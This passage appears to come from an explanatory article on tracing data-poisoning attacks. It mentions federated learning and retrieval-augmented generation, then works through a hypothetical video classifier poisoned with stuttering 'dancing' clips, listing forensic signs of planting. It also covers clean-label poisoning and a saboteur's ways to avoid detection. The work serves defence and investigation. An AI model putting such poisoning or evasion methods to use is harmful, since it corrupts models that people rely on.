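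Later work has extended tracing to other systems, including federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace a misclassification to the parties responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a method for finding poisoned documents in collections that language models search for answers. The method wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of clean texts and missed fewer than 3.2% of poisoned ones. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), the methods for federated learning typically need records of each party's updates during training, which an investigator can't create after the errors appear.

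### Signs that someone planted the clips

Once the service knows which training clips caused the response, it can look for signs of intent in those clips and in the records of where they came from. Each sign could also have an innocent explanation, which the service can often check.

**Identical patterns in unrelated clips.** Suppose the 300 stuttering clips come from 40 uploaders but all freeze for exactly two frames at the same point. Buffering would not normally cause this, but a fault in one model of camera might, and so might an app that drops frames whenever it joins two segments of video. The service can check whether the same app or camera produces the same freeze in clips of cooking and swimming. If it does so only in clips labelled "dancing", a technical fault is a poor explanation. Continuous sound during the freeze is weak evidence of editing. An editor who copied a few frames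 may have left the sound untouched, whereas a poor connection often interrupts both sound and picture, though some connections lose only the picture.

When a label contradicts the content, such as a fight labelled "dancing", the cause may be a saboteur, a careless labeller or an import tool that gave a whole batch the same label. The pattern of mistakes can help identify which. Suppose one annotator labelled 400 clips of fights, 40 of which stutter. The annotator called 30 of the stuttering clips "dancing", but only 6 of the 360 smooth ones. General carelessness would affect both groups about equally, so it does not explain error rates of 75% and 1.7%. But the stutter may also have made the fights hard to recognise. The service can test this by giving the same 40 clips to other annotators without telling them why. If they recognise nearly all the fights, deliberate relabelling becomes more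 likely.

**Traces of editing.** A file's metadata may include the software that last saved it, though a careful saboteur can remove or forge metadata. The video may also show signs of a second round of compression. The contractor may have trimmed and compressed every clip with the same program, so the service should compare the suspect clips with smooth clips from the same delivery. Extra editing in only the suspect clips would be harder to explain. Some software can also be identified from the video itself. *SWIFT* (2026) needed only 20 sample videos to identify, with over 90% accuracy, which of five AI video generators had made a clip. This would help if the suspect clips were artificial, but it wouldn't show who made them or why.

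Mislabelled clips that share an uploader, date or annotator were not necessarily planted. Suppose 30 mislabelled fights all passed through one annotator who handled only 5% of the clips. If clips were assigned independently, this would almost never happen by chance. But if the contractor assigns work in batches, each with a single annotator, the 30 clips may be one batch. A careless annotator would explain the concentration as well as a saboteur would. Clips in a batch often share a date, camera and compression setting too, so the service shouldn't count these as separate coincidences.

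The records may be wrong, because employees sometimes share accounts and an intruder can use a stolen one. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker might craft a misclassification that their method would wrongly trace to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and they say that keeping reliable, tamper-resistant records of where data came from is an unsolved problem. In the stuttering-clip case the contractor keeps the records, so the service should ask for copies made before the investigation began, such as automatic backups.

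### When every label is correct

Clean-label poisoning removes the most useful of these signs, contradictory labels. If the employee added stutter of varying length and position to real dance clips, they would also look like ordinary live streams.

The best remaining evidence would be the original recordings. If the uploaders' copies play smoothly and the delivered copies stutter, something between the uploader and the service added the stutter, possibly a faulty conversion program. To test this, the service can run smooth clips of dances and other actions through the same program. If none come out stuttering, and the contractor's logs show that someone opened only the dance clips in an editor, it is hard to believe the stutter was an accident.

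Comparing the original clips with the delivered copies won't reveal the sabotage if the saboteur uploaded clips that already stuttered and waited for the contractor to collect them. The two would match, and the contractor would have done nothing unusual. The service would have to investigate the accounts that uploaded the clips, for example by checking whether one person controlled several of them or had posted smooth versions of the same dances elsewhere.
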